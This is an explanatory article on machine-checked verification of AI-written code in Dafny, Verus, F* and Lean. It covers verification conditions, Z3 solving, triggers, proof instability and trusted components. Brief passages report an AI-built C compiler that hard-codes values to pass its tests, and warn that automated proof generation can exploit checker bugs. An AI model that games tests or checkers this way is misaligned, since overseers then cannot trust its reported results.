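# Small-kernel proof checking and SMT-backed verification of AI-written code in Dafny, Verus and F*

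## What does it mean to prove a program correct by machine?

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a written specification requires on every possible input, with a computer checking the proof. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and other computer scientists began to work out the underlying logic in the 1960s. For decades only specialists used formal verification, because the proofs took far more labour than the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often contain 3 to 10 times as much proof as code.

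Language models are changing how much of that labour people must do. They write a growing share of new code, and they can write proofs too. If a model has written both a program and its proof, and nobody has read either, whether "verified" means anything depends on what checked the proof and exactly what statement it proved.

### One small program

The following method adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, `:=` assigns a value and `==` means equality.

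```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
    decreases n - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Callers must meet the precondition in the `requires` line, that `n` is not negative. The program then guarantees the postcondition in the `ensures` line, that twice the result equals `n * (n + 1)`. The specification doesn't require a loop, so a one-line method that computed the answer by formula would also meet it.

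For n = 3 the loop makes three passes:

| Moment | i | s | 2 × s | i × (i + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| after pass 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| after pass 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The result is 6, and 12 = 3 × 4, so the postcondition holds. That run is a test, and it checks only the case n = 3. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so testing can never cover every input. Fixed-size machine integers have a finite range, but a function of two 64-bit integers still has 2^128 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

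Tests can also miss the values that matter. *Loops and invariants*, a chapter in the guide to the Rust verifier Verus, uses the same loop with 32-bit numbers. The sum first exceeds 32 bits at n = 92,682, so a test suite that stopped at 90,000 would pass despite the fault. The Verus version excludes the bad values with a precondition that the final sum stay below 2^32. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, warns in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a capable enough AI system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. His example is a C compiler built by AI agents which, he writes, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

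A proof has to cover all values of n at once, which is difficult because the number of passes through the loop depends on n. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it, and that implies the postcondition. The second `invariant` line requires the last two columns of the table to agree, and the verifier has to prove that they agree for every n, not just for n = 3.

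Before the loop, i and s are both 0, and 2 × 0 = 0 × 1. Now take any pass, and assume that 2s = i(i + 1) when it begins. The pass raises i by one and adds the new i to s, so the doubled sum becomes

2(s + i + 1) = i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2),

which is the invariant again with i + 1 in place of i. When the loop ends, its condition `i < n` is false, so i is at least n. The other invariant keeps i from exceeding n. Hence i = n, and 2s = n(n + 1). This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it covers n = 3 and n = 3 billion with the same few lines of algebra.

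If the programmer leaves the bound `i <= n` out of the loop invariant, the program runs exactly as before, but Dafny rejects it. Leino explains in *Developing Verified Programs with Dafny* that everything the verifier can use about the loop's variables after the loop comes from the invariant, so without the bound it can't rule out `i > n`. A rejection may therefore mean that the code is wrong, or only that the verifier needs more help. Dafny's introductory tutorial acknowledges that telling the two apart can be difficult.

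The `decreases` line supplies a termination measure. The quantity n − i shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. Without such a check, a loop with an empty body would preserve its invariants forever and never return an answer. (Dafny can usually guess the measure, and would here.)

Invariants and termination measures are proof annotations, which the programmer writes for the verifier and the computer never executes. Proof annotations also include assertions, which state a fact at one point in the code, and calls to lemmas, which are auxiliary facts with their own proofs. The Verus loop needs an assertion that the next partial sum fits in 32 bits and a call to a lemma that justifies it by showing that these sums never shrink as n grows. In Dafny and similar tools, a language model that has written correct code must still get these annotations right.

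### A solver's verdict or a checked proof

Dafny is an SMT-backed verifier (also called "auto-active"), meaning that the user writes annotations in the program text and an automated solver does most of the proving. A verification condition generator, or VCG, turns the annotated code into verification conditions, logical formulas whose truth implies that the code meets its specification. One of these is essentially the algebra for a single pass: if 2s = i(i + 1), then 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2). An SMT solver, an automated prover for formulas about numbers, arrays, datatypes and the like, then searches for values that would make the formula false. If it establishes that there are none, the condition holds. The solver is usually Z3, from Microsoft Research. The final output is a verdict, and *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) stresses that tools of this family produce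 no explicit proof object to examine afterwards.

In a proof assistant, the user states a theorem and builds a proof of it, mostly with tactics, which are commands that each reduce the current goal to simpler ones. Lean assembles the results into a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it against the rules of the logic. A tactic may contain bugs or consult a language model, but the kernel should reject any proof that contains an invalid step. To verify the summing program this way, the user would define it in the assistant's logic and prove the equation by induction on n, writing out the algebra or automating it. A kernel-checked theorem about the program's defined meaning is called foundational verification.

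The difference in effort can be large. Bakšys and colleagues compare proofs of a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which amounts to showing that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 share no factor greater than 1. Dafny accepts the statement with an empty proof, given a supporting file of definitions and basic facts, some of which are assumed without proof. A Lean proof found by Seed-Prover, an AI system from ByteDance, sets up two auxiliary equations and rewrites the goal half a dozen times.

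This saving requires trusting more software. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must be correct for a "verified" result to be reliable. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verification tools, and the underlying libraries, operating system and hardware. In solver-backed verification, the tools include the VCG and the solver, both large programs. A proof assistant relies on its kernel instead. A fault in either kind of tool that lets it accept a false claim is a soundness bug. This is far more serious than a failure to prove a true claim, which wastes the user's time but doesn't certify anything false.

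### The tools and who uses them

K. Rustan M. Leino created Dafny at Microsoft Research. Amazon Web Services rewrote its policy authorization engine, which decides whether to allow a request, and verified it in Dafny; Bakšys and colleagues report that the engine runs a billion times per second. Verus, which Andrea Lattuada and colleagues presented in 2023, applies the same style of verification to Rust, a language for low-level systems code. Tan notes its use at Microsoft and Amazon, and two of the three best papers at OSDI 2024, a leading conference on operating systems, built on it. Nikhil Swamy and colleagues at Microsoft Research, the French institute Inria and elsewhere developed F*. Its best-known product is HACL*, a library of verified cryptography. F* also has tactics and a richer type system than Dafny, so it partly resembles a proof assistant, but like Dafny and Verus it relies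 on an SMT solver for routine proofs.

De Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research, and the non-profit Lean FRO now develops it. Mathematicians are its most visible users, though Amazon has also used it for Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. Rocq, known as Coq until 2025, grew out of work at Inria in the 1980s. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used it to verify CompCert, a C compiler. Lawrence Paulson in Cambridge and Tobias Nipkow in Munich, among others, developed Isabelle, which was used to verify the operating-system kernel seL4 (an unrelated use of the word "kernel"). Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, the seL4 proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C.

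### Why a proof's author need not be trustworthy

Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, no matter where the factors came from. Proof checking works the same way. A sound checker accepts a proof only if the program meets its specification, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann concludes that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

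This is a good argument, and most of the interest in machine-written proofs rests on it. But it shifts trust to the checker, the specification, and the link between the verified text and the running code, and it can fail at any of the three.

Not every checker fits Kleppmann's description of a small amount of code that is itself verified. Verus's developers say in its guide that they do not currently intend to verify the verifier. Lean's kernel is small, yet in July 2026 the Lean team fixed two soundness bugs in it within a week. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The other, according to the notes for version 4.32.2, allowed a malicious program running inside Lean to get a proof of "False" past the kernel, and any statement can be proved from "False".

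A checker also has to be more reliable when an AI writes the proofs than when a person does. Someone writing proofs in good faith will rarely hit an unusual input that exposes a bug in the checker, but a process that generates thousands of variants and keeps whatever passes is much more likely to. Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, together with code written to exploit bugs.

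A checker cannot supply the specification, because it compares the code with the formula and has no access to what anyone wanted. If the summing method's postcondition were only `s >= 0`, the body `s := 0` would pass. The Dafny tutorial has a similar example, an absolute-value method that always returns zero and meets its postcondition. So a person has to read the specification and make sure that the proof's author has not altered it. De Moura suggests making that reading easier by using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification of a fast one. The Verus guide does this on a small scale. Its recursive function `triangle` defines the sum in a few lines, and the loop's postcondition is that it returns the same number.

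A proof concerns the mathematical meaning of a program's text, but the computer runs the compiler's output, and the link between the two is easy to overlook. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, gives an example. For a slice taken at an extremely distant position in a string, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A theorem about the definition could therefore be false of the program that ran. Amazon's Cedar has a different gap, between a specification in Lean and production code in Rust, which Tan says are connected by rigorous testing.

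AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and its proofs. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. Taken alone, that theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that copy their input unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which another AI agent ran the program on malformed inputs over 105 million times. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every compiled Lean program, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

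Fonseca and colleagues saw much the same pattern nine years earlier in systems written by people. They examined three verified distributed systems, one in Dafny and two in Rocq, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the tooling around the verifiers. Two of the tooling bugs could let an incorrect program pass verification. In more than eight months, they found no bugs in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study did not examine the cores of the verifiers, so it does not measure how often Dafny or Rocq itself goes wrong.

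## What must be trusted when Dafny, Verus or F* accepts a program?

When Dafny accepts the summing method, the user relies on the core that Fonseca and colleagues did not examine. This core consists of several large programs, and tracing the method through them shows where an error could make Dafny accept a false claim.

### From the method to three formulas

Dafny parses a method, checks its types and translates it into a small intermediate language called Boogie. A tool also called Boogie is the verification condition generator (VCG). A separate compiler turns the Dafny code into C# or another language so that it can run (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*).

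Boogie has no need to reason about an unknown number of passes, because the translation cuts the loop open. In simplified form, with J standing for the two invariants together (0 ≤ i ≤ n and 2s = i(i + 1)), the method becomes:

```
assume 0 <= n;
s := 0;  i := 0;
assert J;                      // entry
havoc s, i;  assume J;         // start of an arbitrary pass
if (i < n) {
  i := i + 1;  s := s + i;
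  assert J;                    // preservation
  assume false;                // this path stops here
}
assert 2*s == n*(n+1);         // exit
```

The verifier must prove each `assert`, but it accepts each `assume` without proof. The `havoc` statement discards everything known about s and i, so the assertions after it must hold for any values of s and i that satisfy J, and a single proof covers every pass through the loop.

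Boogie then works backwards from the end. For a statement S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state which guarantees that S finishes with Q true. Bakšys and colleagues give the resulting verification condition as P ⇒ wp(S, Q), where P is the method's precondition and ⇒ means "implies". The rules are mechanical (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

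| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := e | Q, with e written in place of x |
| S; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| assert P | P ∧ Q |
| assume P | P ⇒ Q |
| havoc x | Q for every value of x |
| if b {S} else {T} | (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q)) |

Take the loop body, which must end with J true. Its last statement is `s := s + i`, so Boogie replaces s by s + i in J:

0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ 2(s + i) = i(i + 1).

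The statement before it is `i := i + 1`, so i becomes i + 1 throughout:

0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n ∧ 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2).

This has to follow from what is known at the start of a pass. Doing the same for the other two assertions gives the three verification conditions for the loop:

| Where | Verification condition |
|---|---|
| entry | 0 ≤ n ⇒ 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n ∧ 2·0 = 0·(0 + 1) |
| preservation | 0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ 2s = i(i + 1) ∧ i < n ⇒ 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n ∧ 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2) |
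| exit | 0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ 2s = i(i + 1) ∧ ¬(i < n) ⇒ 2s = n(n + 1) |

The termination measure n − i adds a small obligation of its own to each pass.

If a programmer swapped the two lines of the body, the same rules would require proving 2(s + i) = (i + 1)(i + 2). With i = 0 and s = 0, this equation becomes 0 = 2, so preservation fails and Dafny reports a real bug.

Leaving out the invariant about s has a different effect. Entry and preservation now concern only the bounds on i, and both still hold. The exit condition shrinks to

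0 ≤ i ≤ n ∧ ¬(i < n) ⇒ 2s = n(n + 1),

which is false for n = 3, i = 3, s = 0. The real program never reaches that state, but after the `havoc` nothing in the formula excludes it. Dafny therefore reports that the postcondition might not hold, although the code is correct.

All of this happens before Z3 runs, and Z3 checks only the formulas it receives. If a bug in the translator dropped the preservation assertion or substituted in the wrong order, the verifier could accept a wrong program even if Z3 had no bugs.

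### How Z3 reaches a verdict

Because Z3 looks for a counterexample, it receives the hypotheses together with the negation of the conclusion. For the exit condition the list is

i ≤ n, i ≥ n, 2s = i(i + 1), 2s ≠ n(n + 1).

The two inequalities force i = n. Replacing i with n in the first equation gives 2s = n(n + 1), which contradicts the last item. No values satisfy all the items, so Z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and Dafny counts the condition as proved.

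Z3 can also return "sat" (a counterexample exists) or "unknown", or it can time out. The verifier treats all three as failures, so only a wrong "unsat" is a soundness bug.

Most queries also need a search through cases. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, by Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, traces Z3 on a small example: x < 0, y < 0, and either x + y > 0 or x·y < 0. Z3's SAT solver treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable, ignoring its arithmetic meaning, and looks for values that satisfy the logical structure. Specialised components called theories then check whether those values are consistent with what the comparisons mean. The SAT solver first tries x + y > 0, which the arithmetic theory rejects because two negative numbers can't have a positive sum. It then tries x·y < 0, which the theory also rejects. No cases remain, so Z3 returns "unsat".

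That last objection involves multiplying two variables, called nonlinear arithmetic, which solvers struggle with. If formulas only add integers, compare them and multiply them by constants, some procedures always reach the right answer. No such procedure can exist once formulas can also multiply variables together, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 when he completed the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem. Solvers instead use rules of thumb, such as rules about the signs of products, and may keep creating new products for as long as they run.

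The summing program's preservation condition is easy to prove even though it contains i·i. After the products are multiplied out, Z3 must derive 2s + 2i + 2 = i² + 3i + 2 from 2s = i² + i. It can treat i² as one opaque number and add 2i + 2 to both sides. A proof that depended on how products behave, for instance that a larger factor gives a larger product, would more often need a lemma from the user.

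### Quantifiers and triggers

The conditions above contain no "for all" beyond the free choice of s, i and n, but those for programs with arrays usually do. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus function that scans a vector `a` and keeps an upper bound `ub` on the elements seen so far. Its invariant is that for every j, if 0 ≤ j < i, then a[j] ≤ ub. A solver can't try every j, so it needs a way to pick the useful ones.

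The solver uses triggers, also called patterns. A trigger is an expression attached to a "for all" statement, here a[j], and the solver creates an instance of the statement only when an expression of that shape appears in the query. Suppose the invariant failed after the next pass. The negated goal would then be that a[k] exceeds the new bound for some index k. Since a[k] matches the trigger, the solver instantiates the old invariant with j = k and gets a[k] ≤ ub if k < i. The only other possibility is k = i, and the loop body has just compared that element with the bound, so both cases end in contradiction.

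If a badly chosen trigger matches nothing, the solver never uses the fact and can fail to prove a true statement. If it matches too much, the solver generates more instances of the fact than it can handle. For example, a sorted array can be described by the statement that a[j] ≤ a[j + 1] for every j. If the trigger is a[j], the instance for a[0] mentions a[1], which matches and brings in a[2], and so on without end. Recursive definitions can cause the same problem. Unfolding the `triangle` function from the Verus guide at n produces `triangle` at n − 1, which can be unfolded again. Dafny, Verus and F* all limit this with a setting called fuel, which caps how many times the solver may unfold a definition.

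The tools usually choose triggers automatically, but in different ways. According to *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024), Dafny defaults to broad triggers, which give the solver more chances to finish a proof unaided but can overwhelm it on large projects. Verus picks as few triggers as possible and prompts the user to review doubtful cases, which takes more effort on small programs but helps on large ones.

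Verifiers add background axioms about sequences, vectors and other standard types to their queries, so the solver receives many "for all" statements even when the program contains none. Shah and colleagues print the query for their upper-bound invariant in about 30 lines, but the original, which includes Verus's prelude of axioms, is about 6,000 lines long.

### Proof instability

Z3 uses heuristics to search for a proof from thousands of lines of axioms, so changes that don't affect a query's meaning can still decide whether it finds one in time. For example, renaming a variable or reordering two lemmas may change which case Z3 tries first. Proof instability is the tendency of solver-backed proofs to fail after such changes.

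*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured how often harmless changes to a query affect whether Z3 can solve it. The study took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and made 60 variants of each query by each of three methods: shuffling the order of assertions, renaming symbols and changing Z3's random seed. Z3 had 60 seconds for each variant. Roughly, a query counted as unstable if between 5% and 95% of its variants succeeded, or if the three methods disagreed. The experiment took 578 days of processor time.

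With the newest Z3 of the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The counts of unstable queries that Zhou and colleagues publish give these rates by project:

| Project | Tool | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo (security monitor) | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| VeriBetrKV (key-value store), linear types | Dafny | 5,600 | 3.1% |
| VeriBetrKV, standard version | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| DICE* (secure boot) | F* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
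| Komodo, partial reimplementation | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| vWasm (sandboxing compiler) | F* | 1,755 | 0.2% |

Later work puts the instability rate for Verus at 1%, according to *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* by Shah, Zhou and colleagues. These rates can't be used to rank the tools, because the projects differ in size, subject and care. The developers of vWasm, for example, put a great deal of manual work into stability. They switched off Z3's nonlinear arithmetic, lowered the fuel, chose triggers by hand and used few quantifiers. All the figures come from finished code, whose developers had already fixed the worst cases, so rates during development are probably higher.

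A few per cent of queries amounts to more than 150 in each version of VeriBetrKV. Any of these could fail when someone edits an unrelated line, and the person who sees the failure may never have read the proof that failed.

Upgrading the solver can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under one version of Z3 and unstable under another released eleven months later. They traced two thirds of them to two small changes in how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or". One change added eight lines and deleted two.

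Researchers disagree about how fundamental the instability is. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to facts that the proof doesn't need. Verus already removes definitions that a module cannot reach. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) considers going further, with local proof blocks and quantified facts that the user can switch on where needed.

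Cebeci and colleagues suspect ordinary engineering faults instead. They spent several person-days on each of 11 unstable queries and found a fixable cause every time: bugs in Z3 for six, a wrong setting for two and unsuitable triggers for three. One wrong setting affected a Dafny lemma that lists powers of two. Whether Z3 proved it depended on the random seed until they raised a threshold for instantiating quantifiers, one of Z3's 657 parameters. Eleven queries that they happened to come across can't establish a general rule, and they call their explanation a conjecture. The two explanations are compatible, because extra context gives a fault in the solver more opportunities to affect the result.

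If Z3 is sound, an unstable proof is still valid, because a single "unsat" result is enough even when variants of the query time out. Instability affects trust indirectly, by tying projects to one solver and often to one version of it. In 2023 F* still used a Z3 release about four years old, and Dafny had moved off the same release only that year. A project that stays on an old solver to keep its proofs working also keeps any soundness bugs in that solver.

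### Verus and the Rust compiler

Dafny has to describe memory in its formulas. If a method changes an array, a `modifies` clause must list the array, and the solver has to work out which other objects stay the same. Verus leaves most of this to Rust's type checker, including the borrow checker, which enforces the rule that data can have several references or be open to change, but never both at once.

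*VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) shows how this simplifies proofs, using a function that receives a read-only reference x and a writable reference y. The function reads x, writes 20 through y, calls an unknown function, and reads x again. Rust's rule guarantees that y points elsewhere and that the unknown function can't change x, so Verus can treat x as a plain mathematical value and immediately prove that both reads give the same number. Lattuada and colleagues say that this and other simplifications make Verus's queries orders of magnitude smaller and simpler than those of earlier tools, and they report verification 3 to 61 times faster than the state of the art.

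Some data structures, such as doubly linked lists, cannot follow Rust's ownership rules, so Verus provides special pointer types for them. Each access through such a pointer requires a permission object, which exists only during verification. Rust's ownership rules prevent code from copying this object, so the proof relies on the Rust compiler's ownership checks here too.

Verus sends what remains to Z3, one function at a time. When it checks a caller, it sees only the called function's declared precondition and postcondition, not its body. Nonlinear arithmetic and reasoning about individual bits go into separate queries so that they don't disturb the main one, and users can choose specialised solvers for them. Verus also has a mode for a restricted logic that rules out arithmetic but lets the solver decide every query without help. The Komodo figures suggest that this restriction helps,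 since the Serval version also stays within a decidable logic. Even when the comparison leaves out the Dafny features that Serval lacks, the Serval version is 0.5% unstable, against 4.3% for the Dafny version.

Verus assumes that Rust's standard collections, which come from outside Verus, behave as specified. *APAS-VERUS*, a talk by Milnes about verifying a textbook of algorithms with AI agents, gives the example of `push`, which adds an element to a vector. Its specification states that the new contents equal the old contents with the element appended, provided the length is below the machine's maximum. Proofs about code that calls `push` rely on this specification without checking that Rust's implementation obeys it. Milnes also kept axioms of his own about equality for generic types.

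Annotations can add to what must be trusted in ways that are easy to miss. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* explains that a developer may mark a piece of Rust for Verus to ignore. But if the ignored line declares that values of some type may move between threads, the Rust compiler still acts on it and accepts code that it would otherwise reject. Verus relies on the compiler for that check, so the proof depends on the declaration being correct.

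Verus relies on the Rust compiler both to check some of the proof's premises and to produce the program that runs. When Dafny code is translated to C#, the C# compiler only produces the program.

### F* and its types

F* puts specifications into types. A type in F* may depend on values, so "a natural number s such that 2s = n(n + 1)" is itself a type, and the summing program can be a recursive function that returns one:

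```
open FStar.Mul

let rec sum_to (n: nat) : Tot (s: nat{2 * s == n * (n + 1)}) =
  if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum_to (n - 1)
```

The F* function uses recursion instead of a loop, and the type of the recursive call takes the place of a separate invariant. When F* checks the last line, it can assume that r = sum_to(n − 1) satisfies 2r = (n − 1)n. It must prove that 2(n + r) = n(n + 1), and also that n − 1 is a natural number smaller than n, which ensures that the recursion ends.

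`Tot` is an effect, a label for what a function may do besides returning a value. A function labelled `Tot` always terminates and changes nothing. Other effects cover functions that alter memory, raise exceptions or may run forever. F* computes weakest preconditions for these functions, much as Boogie does.

F*'s type checker settles some obligations by computation and translates the rest for Z3. Z3's logic has no types that depend on values, so the translation turns them into axioms, for example that `sum_to` applied to any natural number gives a result satisfying the equation. These axioms are "for all" statements with triggers, so F* has the difficulties that come with them. Lattuada and colleagues consider the encoding of specification functions in both F* and Dafny heavier than Verus's.

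F* users who can't get Z3 to accept a proof can use tactics. Zhou and colleagues report that some of vWasm's hardest proofs were unstable both in their original form and after F* had simplified them completely. The developers made them stable by writing tactics that simplified chosen parts before F* generated the verification conditions. Users must still trust Z3, and they must also trust the machinery that runs the tactics.

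F* code is usually translated into another language before it runs. This step, called extraction, erases the proofs and produces OCaml, or C if the code is written in a restricted low-level subset of F*. An OCaml or C compiler then produces the machine code. HACL*, for example, is distributed as C.

### The trusted parts, one by one

Lattuada and colleagues list Verus's trusted base in a sentence: the top-level specifications, the verifier, the solvers and the Rust compiler. Laid out for all three tools, with the library assumptions added, the list looks like this:

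| Part | Dafny | Verus | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | parser and type checker | Rust's type and borrow checker, plus Verus's own checks | dependent type checker, effects, tactic engine |
| Translation | Dafny to Boogie, then Boogie to formulas | Verus to formulas | F* to formulas, including its types |
| Background axioms | sets, sequences, memory | vectors, sequences and more; most of a 6,000-line query | typing facts, built-in operations |
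| Solver | Z3, 519,367 lines | Z3, plus optional specialised solvers | Z3 |
| Library assumptions | declarations marked as axioms; outside code | Rust's `Vec`, `HashMap` and others | assumed interfaces to outside code |
| Compiler | Dafny to C#, Java, Go or JavaScript, then that language's tools | Rust compiler and standard library, about 4.5 million lines | extraction to OCaml or C, then that language's compiler |

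The specification and the hardware belong on every list of trusted components. The Z3 figure comes from Shah and colleagues and excludes comments, blank lines and tests. The Rust figure comes from a talk by Milnes, which also puts the whole trusted base of Verus at "easily" 2 million lines. That is inconsistent with 4.5 million for Rust alone, unless he counted only part of Rust. These figures are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates. Line counts for the translators are harder to find. Nezamabadi and colleagues describe Dafny's compiler and its VCG pipeline only as "substantial pieces of software".

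Code size is a crude guide to risk. A proof that uses only integers exercises a small part of Z3, and a fault in Z3's treatment of floating-point numbers can't affect it. Shah and colleagues note that verifiers use few of the features solvers offer and often switch off general-purpose ones. But the combination they do use, quantifiers with arithmetic and datatypes, is intricate. Nezamabadi and colleagues point out that people have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

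Users can also add to what must be trusted by assuming lemmas without proof. Bakšys and colleagues translated olympiad problems into Dafny with a library of 174 lemmas, 160 of which they at first assumed. They later proved 128 of those, 58 of them with an empty proof, so Dafny could have checked more than a third of the assumed lemmas from the start without help. Most of the remaining 32 define functions, such as logarithms, only by their properties. If two such axioms contradicted each other, Dafny could prove anything from them.

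What must be trusted also depends on the choice of compiler. *Testing Dafny*, a paper on finding bugs across the Dafny toolchain, lists separate compilers to C#, Java, Go and JavaScript. The proof covers the Dafny source, so each compiled program also relies on its own compiler to translate that source correctly.

### No proof to check again

When Z3 returns "unsat", none of the three tools normally checks a proof of that answer, as Bakšys and colleagues report. Shah and colleagues (2026), including Verus developer Bryan Parno, write that verification tools trust their existing solvers, in which researchers have found bugs. Milnes (2026) notes that Z3 builds no certified proofs for Verus, but adds that the rival solver cvc5 "might be coming".

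Z3 can produce proofs, so trusting it without them is partly a choice. Producing proofs slows it down. On Verus queries it had solved before, Z3 finished 82.7% within ten seconds with proofs switched on, and 97.7% within a minute. Another program can check a solver's reasoning if the solver writes it down, so *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that compares verified programming across Dafny, Verus and Lean, overstates the limitation when it claims that SMT-based systems "structurally cannot" provide the trust that a kernel does. The claim does describe the tools as people use them today.

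Someone who reruns the verifier on a Dafny program they receive repeats the same translation and usually uses the same solver, so the same mistake would recur. Using a different solver would be a better test, but in 2023 that was barely possible. Zhou and colleagues found that cvc5 couldn't read the queries from Dafny and F* because they used features specific to Z3. After the queries were converted, cvc5 solved only about 14% of those from the Dafny version of Komodo.

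Checking results with a second solver has since become more practical, most clearly for Verus. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, cvc5 solved 95.3% of a held-out set of Verus queries within a minute, but only 54.9% of the F* queries. A Verus user could therefore recheck most conditions with cvc5 today. If both solvers returned "unsat", a solver bug would be a much less likely explanation, but both would be using formulas from the same translator, and neither could detect a condition that the translator had left out.

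## What must be trusted when Lean, Rocq or Isabelle accepts a proof about a program?

Dafny, Verus and F* normally don't produce a proof that a second program can check. A proof assistant either keeps a complete proof or allows only a small part of its code to create theorems. Either way, users no longer have to trust a solver. They still have to trust several other things, some of which the summing program illustrates.

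### The summing program in Lean

This Lean version adapts one in de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026):

```
def sum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => (n + 1) + sum n

theorem sum_eq (k : Nat) : 2 * sum k = k * (k + 1) := by
  induction k with
  | zero => simp [sum]
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [sum, Nat.mul_add, ih, ← Nat.add_mul,
        Nat.add_comm 2 n, Nat.mul_comm]
```

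Everything after `by` is a tactic. The `induction` tactic splits the theorem into the case k = 0, which `simp` settles from the definition, and a step from n to n + 1. In the step, `ih` is the assumption that 2 × sum n = n(n + 1). Each rule inside `rw` then rewrites the left side of the goal:

| Rule | Left side of the goal |
|---|---|
| (start) | 2 × sum (n + 1) |
| `sum` | 2 × (n + 1 + sum n) |
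| `Nat.mul_add` | 2 × (n + 1) + 2 × sum n |
| `ih` | 2 × (n + 1) + n × (n + 1) |
| `Nat.add_mul`, right to left | (2 + n) × (n + 1) |
| `Nat.add_comm`, `Nat.mul_comm` | (n + 1) × (n + 2) |

The right side is also (n + 1)(n + 2), which completes the proof.

The kernel never runs these tactics. In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by type checking it. If P(k) stands for the equation, the tactics build an expression of roughly the form `Nat.rec base step k`, where `base` has type P(0) and `step` has the type "for every n, P(n) implies P(n + 1)". `Nat.rec` is the induction principle for natural numbers, which combines `base` and `step` into a proof of P(k). The kernel computes the type of the whole expression, including every lemma used inside `step`, and compares it with the theorem's statement.

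The `simp` tactic searched a library of rules for ones that applied, and the `rw` tactic found where each named rule fitted. If either had misapplied a rule, the finished expression would have had the wrong type. ammkrn, who developed an independent Lean checker called nanoda, concludes in the note *What is the kernel?* that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to what users must trust.

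This theorem is about a recursive function, as in the F* version. To prove the Dafny method correct in Lean, someone would first have to define in Lean what Dafny's loops and assignments do, and users would have to trust that definition.

### Two kernel designs

Lean keeps the finished expression, so someone who distrusts Lean's developers can write another program to check it, and then needs to trust only that program and the logic itself. A proof assistant satisfies what Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently (quoted in Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). Lean and Rocq both satisfy this criterion.

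Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner invented to save memory. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF (1972), stored full proofs on a computer with little more than 1 MB of memory, shared by dozens of users. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he discarded the proofs and kept only the theorems, as values of a dedicated data type. Only a fixed set of functions, one for each rule of the logic, can create values of that type. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If its inputs don't match that pattern, it fails. Anyone can write a tactic that calls these functions, but the programming language's type checker prevents the tactic from making a theorem any other way.

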